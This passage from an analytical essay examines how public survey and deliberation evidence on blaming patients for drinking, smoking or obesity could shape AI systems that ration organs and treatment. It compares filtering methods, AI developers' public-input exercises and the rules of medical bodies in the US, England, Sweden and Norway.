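A middle position is to let the public decide which of its own preferences a system should act on. This is meant to answer two complaints. If a transplant committee removes drinking from the scores, people who wanted it to count can ask who gave the committee the right to overrule them. If the committee leaves the scores unchanged, heavy drinkers can ask why strangers' quick answers should decide whether they live.

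This is possible because people can hold a preference and also think it shouldn't count. A manager who knows she prefers applicants from her home town might ask a colleague to cover the addresses. Similarly, a respondent might pick the lighter drinker in a hurried choice between two patients and still vote for a rule that hides patients' drinking from the program. A designer who follows that vote overrides the hurried choice without imposing their own values. But people may vote against such a rule, and supporters of this position would then have to accept a penalty for drinkers.

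### Asking which attributes may count

The simplest procedure is to ask people which facts about patients a policy may use, and then ask them to choose between patients described only by those facts. Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney allocation, and health-related behaviour easily qualified as a fact the policy could use. Opponents of blame therefore can't count on this method to exclude it.

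The public also did less of the filtering in that study than it might seem. The researchers kept a category only if more people wanted it included than excluded, but all eight categories in their published list met that condition. Contribution to society had 7 mentions for and 3 against, and the patient's attitude had 6 for and none against. Both were left out because the researchers, without consulting participants, used only the three most popular categories, after which the number of mentions fell sharply. If they had used more categories, the algorithm could have ranked patients by their contribution to society.

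The wording of the survey question matters as much as the cut-off. Suppose a hospital used the Portuguese survey to decide what may count, and included any factor that more respondents accepted than rejected. More respondents rejected than accepted lower priority for unhealthy lifestyles in general, so lifestyle would not count. But when asked about particular behaviours when rationing is necessary, between half and two-thirds accepted lower priority for smoking and for heavy drinking, so both would count. A two-thirds cut-off would exclude them under either wording.

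A high threshold is defensible, since many countries require more than a simple majority to change basic rights. But anyone who proposes two-thirds after reading these results knows how it would affect the penalty for drinkers. A hospital could reduce this problem by publishing the question and the threshold before it collects any answers. The hospital would still choose both, but not to reach a particular result.

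### Testing public views against ethical theories

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose a more demanding procedure in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*. They adapt John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts their judgments about particular cases and their general principles until the two fit together. In the collective version, the judgments come from public surveys, and policymakers test them against several ethical theories.

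Savulescu and his co-authors reject programming cars with whatever the Moral Machine's visitors preferred, because the public probably also has preferences that no policy should follow, such as saving members of one's own ethnic group. But they also reject leaving the matter to ethical theory, because theories conflict and rest partly on the intuitions of "a handful of moral philosophers", who, like the public, can be swayed by how a question is worded.

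Their procedure starts by screening the survey data. Researchers check that the answers don't depend on wording, order or passing mood, that respondents understood the question and had time to reflect, and that the sample represents the population. Where possible, they also compare the answers with behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues note that fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The kidney survey would probably fail this screening, because its online respondents spent about 15 seconds on each pair and could not choose equal treatment.

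Policymakers then ask which theories support the preferences that remain. Savulescu and colleagues work through some of the Moral Machine's results using three theories:

- Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being.
- Contractualists want the rule that people would choose if they didn't know who they would be.
- Kantians want equal respect for everyone, which on a strict reading rules out trading one person's life against another's.

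None of these theories supports sparing women over men, so the filter removes that preference, however popular it is. It keeps the preference for saving more lives, which utilitarians, contractualists and the public all support, despite the strict Kantian objection. Age is a less clear case. The paper suggests that large differences in age might count while small ones do not, partly because people in an earlier study often preferred to toss a coin when choosing between an infant who would live to 40 and one who would live to 41.

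Savulescu and colleagues say only that ethical theories might diverge widely on responsibility. Utilitarians would ask about consequences, such as whether a penalty deters anyone, while contractualists could appeal to what people deserve. They say their method could make progress on organ allocation, but they don't apply it.

The appeal to desert is hard to make on their own simplified account of contractualism. Someone who might turn out to be either of two patients who would benefit equally from a kidney has the same chance of getting one with or without the penalty, as in Harsanyi's test of impartiality. A contractualist could reply that people can avoid the penalty by drinking less, which makes the rule easier to accept in advance. This reply is reasonable for people who control their drinking, but not for those with an addiction.

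Much therefore depends on which theories the policymakers consult. The three in the paper only weakly support the preference against drinkers, but luck egalitarianism, which isn't among them, would support it directly. Savulescu and colleagues want to include theories that philosophers take seriously, so luck egalitarianism would be hard to leave out. The theories would then be split, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready recipe for such cases, though they think public attitudes should count for more where reasonable people disagree. The decision would then depend again on the surveys, which would support a penalty for smokers in the Philippines and count against one in Russia.

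The paper also treats agreement across cultures as extra evidence for an intuition. This strengthens the case for the preference for lawful pedestrians, which all three of the Moral Machine's clusters of countries shared, but not for the preference for non-smokers, because support for that varied widely between countries.

The public only partly controls this filter. Citizens' juries can deliberate first, and discussion may change their members' views, but a small group of policymakers and experts then decides which views to keep. Savulescu and colleagues consider this unavoidable for technically complex policies, and the result still has to go through the ordinary democratic process. Their argument is convincing for matters like transplant survival, but less so for whether a drinker has a weaker claim to a kidney, because knowing more about surgery or law doesn't settle that question.

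### Asking about results instead of patients

A person who chooses between two patients is in effect designing an allocation rule one decision at a time, without seeing how the rule would affect everyone else. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this confuses means with ends. They instead ask people what a transplant system should achieve and use a program to work out which patients to choose.

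Each question in their survey compares two possible results for the whole country. In one example, option B gives an average of 10.4 extra years of life per donor heart and option A gives 9.7. Among patients who don't get a transplant, 67.4% survive their first year on the waiting list under B and 53.5% under A. But B gives transplants to fewer patients from disadvantaged communities, 57.2% compared with 62.6% under A. The participant picks one option or says the two are too close to call.

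The program assumes that each person scores a result by adding up six goals:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here x is how well the system does on a goal, from 0 to 1, and w is how much the person cares about that goal. If someone prefers B to A, their weights must score B at least as high as A, so the program discards weights that don't, allowing a small margin for inconsistent answers. It then picks another question that will narrow down the remaining weights. Participants needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The estimated weights correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further questions.

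Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and used US records from January to March 2019 to train a program on the combined goals. They then simulated April to December under the program's policy, the current US policy, and a rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years.

| Goal | Average weight | Current policy | Most years gained | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
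| Years of life gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival among patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
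| Miles each heart travels (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score as a share of the best achievable | – | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.95 is very high, because the best achievable score is that of a program that knows in advance which patients and hearts will arrive. But the simple rule reaches 0.92 without using anyone's weights, so most of the improvement on the current policy comes from giving hearts to patients who gain more years. The survey's main contribution is a higher transplant rate for disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients.

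The scores also measure success by the goals of only 26 people, 14 of whom had doctorates. The researchers recruited them through academic communities. Another 22 people quit after about eight questions on average. A different group might have had other goals for the system, and the current policy could then have scored better or worse.

None of the six goals concerns blame. The researchers chose the goals with clinical experts, drawing on earlier work on heart allocation. Participants could only weigh the goals on the list, so someone who thinks smokers should wait longer for a heart had no way to say so. The public didn't choose to leave blame out, though opponents of blame might welcome the omission. In this respect, the heart study gave people less control over the filter than the kidney study did, because the kidney researchers began by asking what should count.

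A list of goals could include responsibility. Suppose the survey had a seventh goal, the percentage of hearts that go to patients whose conduct didn't contribute to their illness. Suppose also that people gave it a weight of 0.05 and the other weights shrank by 5% to make room. Raising that percentage from 60 to 80 would add 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010 to the score. The scale for years of life runs from 5 to 22, so an extra year per heart adds

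0.95 × 0.37 / 17 ≈ 0.021

The program would therefore give up almost half a year of life per heart to direct more hearts to patients who were not to blame for their illness. The example in the survey implies about 3,500 hearts a year, so the total loss would be roughly 1,700 years of life annually. Some people who would pick the non-smoker of two similar patients might reject that loss, and others might think it fair. A survey about pairs of patients doesn't show respondents the loss, which is the best reason to ask them about results as well.

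Many people seem to want responsibility to matter only when patients are otherwise similar, and a formula that adds up goals can only approximate that by giving responsibility a very small weight. Zilberstein and colleagues checked whether their formula was missing such exceptions. They gave language models 13 participants' written explanations, and the models predicted those participants' answers no better than the formula did (at most 79%, against 82%). But the explanations were about the six goals, so we can't tell from this result whether a formula would capture people's views of blame.

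### Limiting the harm to people who disagree

Another proposal leaves every preference in the total but limits how badly the result can go for anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues would have a system maximise people's combined welfare on the condition that each person's welfare stays above a floor:

maximise w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ, with every Uᵢ at least bᵢ

Here Uᵢ measures how well the system's decisions match person i's preferences. It is zero if the decisions match only as well as coin tosses would, and negative if they mostly go against those preferences. The floor bᵢ is the lowest value of Uᵢ the designer will allow.

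In an invented example, a system repeatedly has to choose whether to give a kidney to a light drinker or to a heavy drinker who would gain more from it. Seventy per cent of people want the light drinker to get it, 30% want the heavy drinker to, and both groups care equally. A person's welfare is 0.5 if their side always wins and −0.5 if it always loses.

| Floor | How often the light drinker gets the kidney | Majority's welfare | Minority's welfare | Combined welfare |
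|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.20 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In the middle row, the minority's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.7, which balances the two sides and lets the system divide the kidneys between them.

When there is only one issue, a floor of zero is so strict that even one dissenter in a million could force the system to toss a coin every time. Real systems make many kinds of decision, so they can often compensate a dissenter on another issue with less loss to everyone else. When the researchers applied floors to 2,387 people's ratings of chatbot answers, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for most of the drop.

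This protection has a serious gap for patients. If a respondent thinks obesity should make no difference, the model gives it a weight of zero and records no loss for that respondent when the system breaks a tie against an obese patient. The model therefore treats an objection in principle as indifference. The gap is wider in the kidney data, because respondents mostly agreed on the direction in which each fact should count and disagreed only about how much. If nearly everyone leans against obese patients to some degree, few respondents will fall below their floors and the penalty will barely change.

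The same mathematics also allows limits on how far the decisions favour one kind of patient over another, which could protect patients directly. In the example, the public could require that heavy drinkers get at least 40% of the kidneys in such contests, which would produce the 60% in the middle row. People who want drinking to count, but not to settle every case, could then say how much it should count. Somebody would still have to choose the number, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who.

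### What AI developers have done with public input

AI companies have consulted the public about how chatbots should behave, not who should get a kidney, but these consultations are useful evidence of how much control a developer will give the public. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise with about 1,000 Americans, a principle needed enough support from both of the opinion groups that emerged from the voting. This rule is itself a filter, because neither group can impose a principle that the other rejects.

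A rule like this could block the penalty for smokers. If a principle needed a majority among both smokers and non-smokers, the penalty would fail on the international heart surgery figures, where 25% of smokers and 47% of non-smokers supported it. A principle that smoking should make no difference would pass. Even in a country where most non-smokers favour the penalty, smokers could block it, so the people who would lose priority would have more protection than in an ordinary vote. But Anthropic's groups came from patterns in the voting, and patients at risk of losing priority might not form a separate group.

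OpenAI has moved more gradually. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies with around 1,000 people as preparation for much broader public input into the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models. The exercise OpenAI published in August 2025 was about the same size. About a third of participants lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each one. They didn't read the rules. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

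That figure probably overstates how far the public independently endorsed the rules. As OpenAI acknowledges, the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which may have influenced how it read the rules. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and a reasoning model each drafted some of the proposed changes to the Model Spec. Some proposals would have changed a principle, and others only clarified its wording. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's authority order. Its internal reviewers also considered the company's safety policy, changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

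One of OpenAI's reasons for caution applies equally to rationing. Participants judged one answer at a time, so their rankings couldn't reflect the effects of a model giving the same kind of answer to millions of people. OpenAI's example is political persuasion aimed at particular groups. The kidney survey had the same weakness, because people choosing between two patients couldn't see that the penalty for drinking would fall mainly on patients with hard-to-match blood types. This is a good reason to show people the wider effects and ask them again. OpenAI didn't do this, and says it never checked its final proposals with the participants.

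A later analysis by OpenAI examined the criteria people used to judge the answers. Participants rated each criterion from −10, for something a model should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. They could also write their own criteria, but other participants did not see them. If someone had written that a chatbot should never blame patients for their illness, OpenAI could not have learned how many others agreed.

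OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. More feedback would tell OpenAI more about what people want but wouldn't by itself give them control of the filter. Under the 2025 procedure, the company could drop a penalty for drinkers even if the public supported it, or keep one the public had rejected, and participants could not reverse either decision.

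## Whether the answers express responsibility and whether they last

The four positions depend on facts about the survey answers as well as on values. Someone who defends the penalty as just can cite the surveys only if respondents were judging responsibility. A developer who builds the answers into a program assumes that people wouldn't answer very differently after thinking about the questions for two weeks.

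### Two studies of prospective jurors

In *Social Acceptability, Personal Responsibility, and Prognosis in Public Judgments and Transplant Allocation*, Ubel, Baron and Asch (1999) asked 283 prospective jurors in Philadelphia to distribute hearts between patients with and without a history of risky behaviour. The behaviours were smoking, injecting drugs, and eating a high-fat diet against doctors' advice. Each juror randomly received one of five versions of the questionnaire, which differed in which patients were likely to do better after a transplant and in whether the behaviour had caused the organ failure.

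This design can separate responsibility from prognosis and worth. The cause of the organ failure made no significant difference to the jurors' choices, although jurors who cared about responsibility should have given fewer hearts to smokers when smoking had caused the failure than when it hadn't. Prognosis and the type of behaviour did affect their choices. They gave fewer hearts to people who injected drugs than to smokers or people with fatty diets, even when the drug users stood to do better after the transplant. Ubel and his co-authors concluded that many people think such patients are simply less worthy of an organ.

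Some of the same researchers got a different result in a second study, *Allocation of transplantable organs* (Ubel, Jepson and colleagues, 2001), which asked prospective jurors to divide 100 organs between two groups of 100 patients. One group had a history of drinking or smoking and a poorer prognosis. In some scenarios the behaviour had caused the organ failure, and in others it had only worsened the patients' chances after a transplant. The jurors gave the drinkers and smokers 33% of the organs on average, and significantly fewer when the behaviour had caused the disease. Jurors who had never smoked penalised these patients most, and current smokers least.

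The group with unhealthy habits always had the worse prognosis, so the 33% is not a measure of blame. Jurors who wanted only the best results would have given that group none of the 100 organs, and jurors who wanted only equal treatment would have given it 50, so the average lies between the two. The effect of responsibility is the difference in that group's share between the scenarios where the behaviour caused the disease and those where it didn't.

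The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In 1999 each juror saw only one version, so none could compare a smoker who had caused their own heart disease with one who hadn't. Only about 57 people answered each version, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In 2001 each juror worked through four scenarios, which made the cause of the illness easier to notice and the test more sensitive. This design may also have suggested to jurors that the cause ought to matter.

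The behaviours studied also differed. Injecting drugs is illegal and widely despised, and strong feelings about drug users could have outweighed any interest in what caused the illness. The later study covered only drinking and smoking. Its jurors treated the two much the same, whereas the Portuguese and German respondents were harder on drinkers than on smokers.

Together, the studies suggest that all three reasons affect people's choices. Responsibility counts against smokers and drinkers, at least when people can compare cases, and low regard for the patient counts heavily against drug users. Neither result shows how much each reason contributes to the lower priority people give a heavy drinker.

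### Sports injuries, second chances and what patients knew

Answers about a group that few people look down on give better evidence that people are judging responsibility. Singh and colleagues showed their 1,030 British respondents pairs of prevention programmes and asked them to choose one from each pair. Every programme would cost £200,000 and spare 1,000 people three months of moderate ill health, so respondents had no stated medical reason to prefer one. The table shows how they compared three of the programmes with one that prevented genetic disorders.

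| Programme | Put preventing genetic disorders first (%) | Indifferent (%) | Put this programme first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle diseases, such as those caused by smoking or drinking | 61 | 21 | 18 |
| Sports injuries | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Injuries to health service staff | 57 | 27 | 16 |

Respondents gave sports injuries much lower priority than lifestyle diseases, the opposite of what we would expect if contempt for smokers and drinkers explained these answers. In optional comments on each choice, they cited responsibility more often than any other reason. Many of those who put genetic disorders first wrote that nobody is at fault for a genetic disorder, while people choose how they live. Some argued that health workers know the risks of the job they chose. The comments are weaker evidence than the low priority for sports injuries, because people may disguise dislike as a point about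 responsibility.

About a third of respondents didn't accept the stated facts at least once, and wrote that one kind of illness was more serious or more likely than the other. Among the 684 who never did this, 59% still put genetic disorders ahead of lifestyle diseases and 80% put them ahead of sports injuries. The study is weaker evidence about rationing treatment because it concerned prevention, and declining to fund safer sports equipment is a much milder step than passing over an injured player who needs surgery.

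Chan and colleagues (2024), whose results Hosseini and colleagues use as a baseline for testing language models, returned to choices between two kidney patients. Patient A had no history of unhealthy behavior, while Patient B drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badily, and then either stopped or carried on after diagnosis. Stopping can't undo the damage, so someone who cares only about what caused the illness should treat both kinds of B alike, but someone judging B's character might forgive the one who stopped.

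Participants rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at an average of 4.42 across both kinds of B, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 meant "definitely responsible". Most participants gave the kidney to A, although they could have left the decision to chance. In other surveys, that option has sharply reduced the number of people who favour one patient. However, each scenario described A as receiving the treatment because of B's behaviour, which may have made this outcome seem normal.

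A separate set of scenarios varied what B had known about the danger. When B had no access to this information, participants lowered their ratings of B's responsibility less than language models did. Ignorance of the risk reduces responsibility, so this is a hint that people are partly judging the conduct or the person.

Concern about prognosis can also lead people to give answers that look like blame. In *Right to recommend, wrong to require*, 86.6% of the public thought it right to make an operation conditional on giving up smoking for four weeks before and after it. This condition depends on whether the patient smokes around the time of the operation, when smoking can cause complications, and not on how far smoking contributed to the illness. It would allow the operation for a lifelong smoker who stops for those eight weeks but not for someone who took up smoking last year and won't stop.

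People mix these reasons in conversation as well. In the focus groups described in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, whether patients were to blame for their illness caused more moral discomfort than any other topic. One participant contrasted people who are ill from birth with those who need an organ through negligence. Another thought it wrong to exclude people just for being alcoholics or smokers, but acceptable to pass over them because they do worse after transplants. Others doubted that anyone could tell when a patient was accountable, or wanted patients to have a second chance.

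### Two meetings in York

Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, tested whether such answers survive discussion. They wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen patients of two general practices in York. Of the 207 who agreed to take part, they invited 72, and 60 came. The participants met twice, a fortnight apart, in ten groups of five to seven people. Each meeting lasted about two hours.

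Everyone filled in a questionnaire near the start of the first meeting, before discussing its questions. The groups then talked about their answers and worked through hypothetical choices between patients. Two researchers made sure everyone had a chance to speak but supplied no new facts. At the end of the second meeting, participants answered three of the original questions again. One was what priority to give people who are largely responsible for their own illness. Another was whether each of 21 characteristics, including smoking, heavy drinking and illegal drug use, should raise or lower a patient's priority.

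| View | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Lower priority for people largely responsible for their illness | 17 (28%) | 21 (35%) |
| The same priority for them as for others | 40 (67%) | 39 (65%) |
| Higher priority for them | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| Lower priority for heavy drinkers | About half | 22 (37%) |
| Lower priority for smokers | About half | 19 (32%) |

The last two figures in the right-hand column follow from percentages that Dolan and colleagues give separately for smokers and non-smokers. After discussion, 20% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers wanted lower priority for people responsible for their illness. Those percentages add up to 21 people only if the sample had 15 smokers and 45 non-smokers. In that case, the 13% of smokers and 44% of non-smokers who would give heavy drinkers lower priority make 2 + 20 = 22 people. The 13% of smokers and 38% of non-smokers who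 would give smokers lower priority make 2 + 17 = 19. Support for giving illegal drug users lower priority also started at about half and fell significantly.

Dolan and colleagues emphasise that people became less willing to penalise these groups after discussion, but support for the general principle that responsibility should count didn't fall. Before discussion, many participants would have penalised drinkers or smokers without accepting that principle, an inconsistency that also appeared in the Portuguese survey. Afterwards, about a third wanted lower priority whichever way the researchers asked. Discussion seems to have brought people's views of particular groups into line with their principles, and the part of the penalty that disappeared may have been the part least related to responsibility.

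A more general reluctance to distinguish between patients could also explain the fall. Across all 21 characteristics, 105 answers changed from higher or lower priority to the same priority, and only 17 changed the other way. For example, fewer people wanted to favour the elderly after discussion. The number who treated every characteristic as irrelevant rose from 6 to 11. This reluctance didn't extend to the question about responsibility, though, where nine people moved from equal to lower priority and six moved from lower to equal.

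### Whether discussion or pressure changed their minds

Sixty people from two practices can't represent Britain, and people willing to spend two evenings discussing health policy may be more open to persuasion than most. Support for penalising drinkers fell by only about eight people. No control group answered the questionnaire twice without discussion, and people might become more cautious simply by seeing the same questions again. Random changes of mind don't explain a ratio of 105 to 17, because they would probably have moved similar numbers in each direction.

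Participants may also have felt pressure to agree, since the groups had to reach joint decisions and calling for penalties on smokers is awkward with a smoker in the group. Two details count against this explanation. The people who changed their views were scattered randomly across the ten groups, which wouldn't happen if a few forceful speakers had won over their own groups. Pressure to be kind should have reduced support for the general principle as well.

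*Does deliberation make a difference?* (Abelson, Eyles and colleagues, 2003) supplied the missing control by comparing different amounts of deliberation in a study of how a community should set its health goals. It measured participants' views before and after, and found that deliberation affected them. Views seemed more open to change as deliberation increased, though deliberation could also entrench them.

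Other deliberative studies confirm that people change their minds, but don't show that they become more lenient. In *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation*, a study of rules for rationing intensive care in a pandemic, 41 of 46 participants reported some change in their view of the criteria, and 14 of those reported a total change. These are self-reports, and participants may exaggerate how much their views changed after an event designed to make them think.

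The citizens' panel in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting* moved in nearly the opposite direction from the York groups. Support for setting priorities grew, and a new viewpoint emerged that favoured considering patients' characteristics, such as age. Views on equal access and on giving priority by need and health gain stayed fairly stable. Discussing costs may lead a panel to accept distinctions that a group without a budget to consider would rather avoid.

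Deliberation can also increase disagreement. In *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying*, most jurors began in favour of changing the law, some were unsure and one was opposed. By the end, nine were firmly in favour, one was undecided and five were firmly opposed, four of whom had started out unsure or supportive. Pressure to agree evidently doesn't always produce agreement, even when a jury is supposed to reach a verdict.

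We therefore can't predict from these studies what a large, representative and well-informed panel would decide about heavy drinkers. Discussion can change enough answers to matter, and the best evidence on blame is still the York study, which is small and more than 25 years old.

### The same person on different days

People's answers also vary when nobody gives them a reason to reconsider. Boerstler and colleagues asked participants to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the first study, patients differed in expected years of life, child dependants, past crimes and drinks per day before diagnosis. The second study replaced drinking with obesity and changed some other features. The researchers excluded people who answered too few questions, which left 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

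On pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hardest pairs in the second study, they did so 86–88% of the time, and 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. On one of the hard pairs, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. They were least consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The patients in every repeated pair differed in at least three features, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean a changed view of drinking.

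The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then checked how often two models would choose the same patient across every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they did the same with artificial answers from a rule that never changed.

| Models compared | First study, with drinking (%) | Second study, with obesity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 80 | 78 |
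| The same person in different sessions | 85 | 83 |
| One fixed rule in different sessions | 90 | 89 |

Even when answers follow a fixed rule, the models agree only about 90% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. For real people, agreement is about six points lower. Two models of the same person agree only about five points more often than models of two different people. The true gap is probably larger, because the models compared across people were fitted to all of each person's sessions and so had less random error.

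This matters a great deal for a program meant to act on one person's values, but less for one that combines thousands of people's answers. Suppose that 70% of people favour the lighter drinker, and that everyone gives the opposite of their real view 14% of the time. The survey would then record

0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 ≈ 0.64

The lighter drinker still scores higher, but the gap between the two patients' scores in the usual statistical model shrinks from 0.85 to 0.59. Random inconsistency therefore makes the public look about 30% less hostile to drinkers than it is. The fall in York suggests that a quick survey has the opposite effect, making the public look more hostile than it would be after discussion. Surveying more people would reduce the statistical uncertainty in both cases but would not correct either bias.

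In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants revised an opinion while explaining how they would allocate kidneys. Six lacked confidence in some of their choices and said that more information about the patients might change them. An ordinary survey doesn't distinguish hesitant answers from firm ones.

### Consequences for the four positions

People who would keep the penalty because the public supports it have to say which answers represent the public's view. In York, opinion on heavy drinkers was evenly divided before discussion and nearly two to one against a penalty afterwards. Defenders can point out that elections count hasty votes too, but voters have usually heard a campaign first. The jurors' choices also cast doubt on the premise that the public has a reasonable view about responsibility. The answers about drinkers and smokers fit that premise fairly well,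 but the answers about drug users fit it badly, since jurors put them last even when drugs had not caused the illness and the transplant would have worked better for them.

People who think the penalty is fair needn't worry if public opinion changes, because a majority can be wrong before or after a discussion. They can take some comfort from York, where the principle that responsibility matters held up while the harsher treatment of particular groups declined. But they can't take the size of the penalty directly from a survey, because only part of it may reflect responsibility. Suppose jurors gave smokers 28 organs out of 100 when smoking had caused the disease and 38 when it had only worsened the prognosis (invented figures). In the first case smokers get 22 fewer organs than an equal share of 50, but only 10 of those 22 are due to responsibility, the difference between the two cases. A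 program that applied the whole penalty would be more than twice as harsh as the principle supports.

Opponents who want to filter out malice can cite how respondents treated drug users, but they can't dismiss the whole preference as prejudice. Sports injuries ranked below smoking-related disease, and about a third of the York participants still wanted responsibility to count after two meetings. If opponents discard the penalty because it fades on reflection, they must also discard the preference for elderly patients, which faded in the same discussions. An objection based on equal claims to treatment avoids these difficulties because it would apply even if everyone supported the penalty and never wavered.

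The proposal to let the public set the filter gains the most from the York results, because discussion made people's answers to different questions more consistent. A panel could also use the jurors' scenarios to decide separately whether cause, prognosis and type of behaviour should count. However, the panel might not want to make these decisions. At the first York meeting, most participants wanted the public to have more say in setting priorities and managers to have less, but both views had lost support by the end of the second. On the assisted dying jury, the number who wanted a referendum fell from twelve to nine. Supporters of the proposal would have to let the public hand the decision to a committee, and they would have to decide beforehand whether the public could later take it back.

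## What medical authorities do about patients who contributed to their illness

Long before AI developers faced the question, doctors and health agencies had to decide how to treat patients who contributed to their own illness. Several national bodies tell doctors or committees to ignore past conduct, although much of the public would take it into account. If these bodies have the authority to do that, an AI developer might adopt one of their rules instead of writing its own or putting the question to a vote.

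### The American rule

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the main professional body for doctors in the United States, and its code of ethics covers how to allocate organs, intensive care beds and other scarce treatments. Under AMA's *11.1.3 Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*, allocation policies should not consider "patient contribution to illness", social worth or past use of resources. AMA's *1.1.4 Patient responsibilities* (2022) includes a duty to adopt healthy habits, but a patient who neglects it keeps the same claim to treatment.

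The AMA's ethics council explained the rule in a 1993 report. Some of its reasons, such as the role of family history in alcoholism, match philosophers' objections to blame. The council also complained that people blame selectively. It doubted that many would give lower priority to a wealthy heart patient with a stressful job, or deny intensive care to an injured skydiver. The surveys suggest that the council was partly wrong, since British and German respondents were also hard on people who take risks in sport.

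Under the council's approach, a patient's behaviour can still count, but only if it directly and substantially reduces the patient's chance of responding to treatment, and only after doctors or others have made reasonable extra efforts to overcome the problem. For a heavy drinker, that could mean trying rehabilitation.

Even then, the council thought it more justified to prefer a kidney patient with an 80% chance of a lasting transplant over one with a 10% chance than to prefer 60% over 40%. When the differences were small, it wanted hospitals to treat patients in order of arrival, with safeguards for people diagnosed late because they have no insurance. The kidney exchange program instead used patients' drinking to choose between two sets of transplants when the medical case for each was equal.

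A developer who cites this code to exclude drinking as a factor in priority also has to accept the rest of the code. The council's ban on considering social worth also rules out giving priority to people with dependants, which some respondents in the kidney study wanted.

### England, Sweden and Norway

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. In its first statement of principles, in 2005, NICE said that it should avoid denying care to patients whose conditions were or might be self-inflicted. Public Finance's *The National Wealth Service* praised this as a "convincing middle course". According to its *Our principles*, NICE still follows its normal approach even when someone's behaviour may have caused their condition. But it may take behaviour into account if the behaviour is likely to continue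 and to make a treatment less effective or less cost-effective.

Suppose a drug costs £12,000 per patient and adds one year of healthy life for most people, but only half a year for those who keep smoking. The drug therefore costs £12,000 per healthy year for most patients and £24,000 for continuing smokers. If the health service pays up to £20,000 per healthy year, the exception could exclude the smokers. A patient whose smoking caused the disease but who has since quit would get the drug, while someone who started smoking after falling ill might not. A rule based on blame for the illness would treat the first patient worse than the second.

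Sweden's rule is similar. In a 1995 report published by the Swedish government, a commission on health priorities concluded that patients should not get worse treatment because they caused their own illness. One of its reasons was that harmful habits usually start early in life and are more common among people with less education, so a penalty would widen class differences. It also asked whether an injury during daily exercise would count as self-inflicted. The commission said future conduct could matter if it threatened the result of treatment, such as drinking after a liver transplant or athletes training hard too soon after an operation.

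The commission also rejected giving priority to people whom society had harmed, such as workers exposed to asbestos and patients injured by medical care. It decided that they might deserve money but not faster treatment. British respondents, by contrast, gave high priority to preventing infections caught in hospital. A developer who used the Swedish rule would therefore have to keep the AI system from favoring patients harmed by others, as well as from giving lower priority to patients who contributed to their illness.

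Swedish experts have not entirely settled whether patients' responsibility for their illness should affect their priority. The national principles expressly forbid using past behaviour to set priorities, but in 2007 the National Centre for Priority Setting in Health Care suggested adding a principle of responsibility, according to *Personal responsibility for health*, a study of Swedish family doctors. Sandman (2025), in a presentation for the centre, still finds it somewhat unclear how to weigh patients' responsibility for their lifestyles, and proposes a review of the principles.

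Norway does not use responsibility for illness as a separate criterion for setting patient priority. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* explains that the law bases priorities in specialist care on severity, benefit and cost-effectiveness. Norwegian policy documents have repeatedly rejected responsibility as a general criterion, though some let it count when a patient repeats the harmful behaviour after treatment. That exception resembles a lifestyle contract, and it can penalise patients for their conduct even if a second treatment would work as well as the first.

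| Body | Past conduct | Future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| AMA | Should not affect allocation | Can count if it directly and substantially reduces benefit and extra help has failed |
| NICE | Does not change the normal approach | Can count if it is likely to continue and make treatment less effective or cost-effective |
| Sweden | Must not affect priority | Can count if it will strongly affect the outcome |

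### Sobriety before a liver transplant

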